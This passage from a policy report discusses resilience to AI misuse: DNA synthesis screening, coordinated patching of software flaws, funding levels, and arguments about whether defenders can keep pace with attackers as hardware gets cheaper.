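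Many resilience measures work regardless of who trained the model or what hardware they used. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, which would hinder someone who had learned from an AI how to make a pathogen. The June executive order includes another such measure, a clearinghouse that coordinates AI-assisted searches for software flaws and distributes fixes to hospitals, banks and utilities.

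Planners still have to decide which harms to prepare for, and they will miss some. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) therefore treats resilience as the ability to keep adapting as new risks appear, not as a fixed set of defenses.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favors resilience over restrictions on what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Private money may help. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. That is about an eighth of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can protect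 against its risks.

Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience can be enough, because some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Biological weapons are their main example. Even where defenders could eventually win, as in computer security, attackers may get the tools first. Faster hardware would make this worse. In the example of Capability X, a defense that took three years to install would be ready before smaller companies could train the dangerous model, but a tenfold jump in price-performance would let them train it more than a year before the defense was ready.
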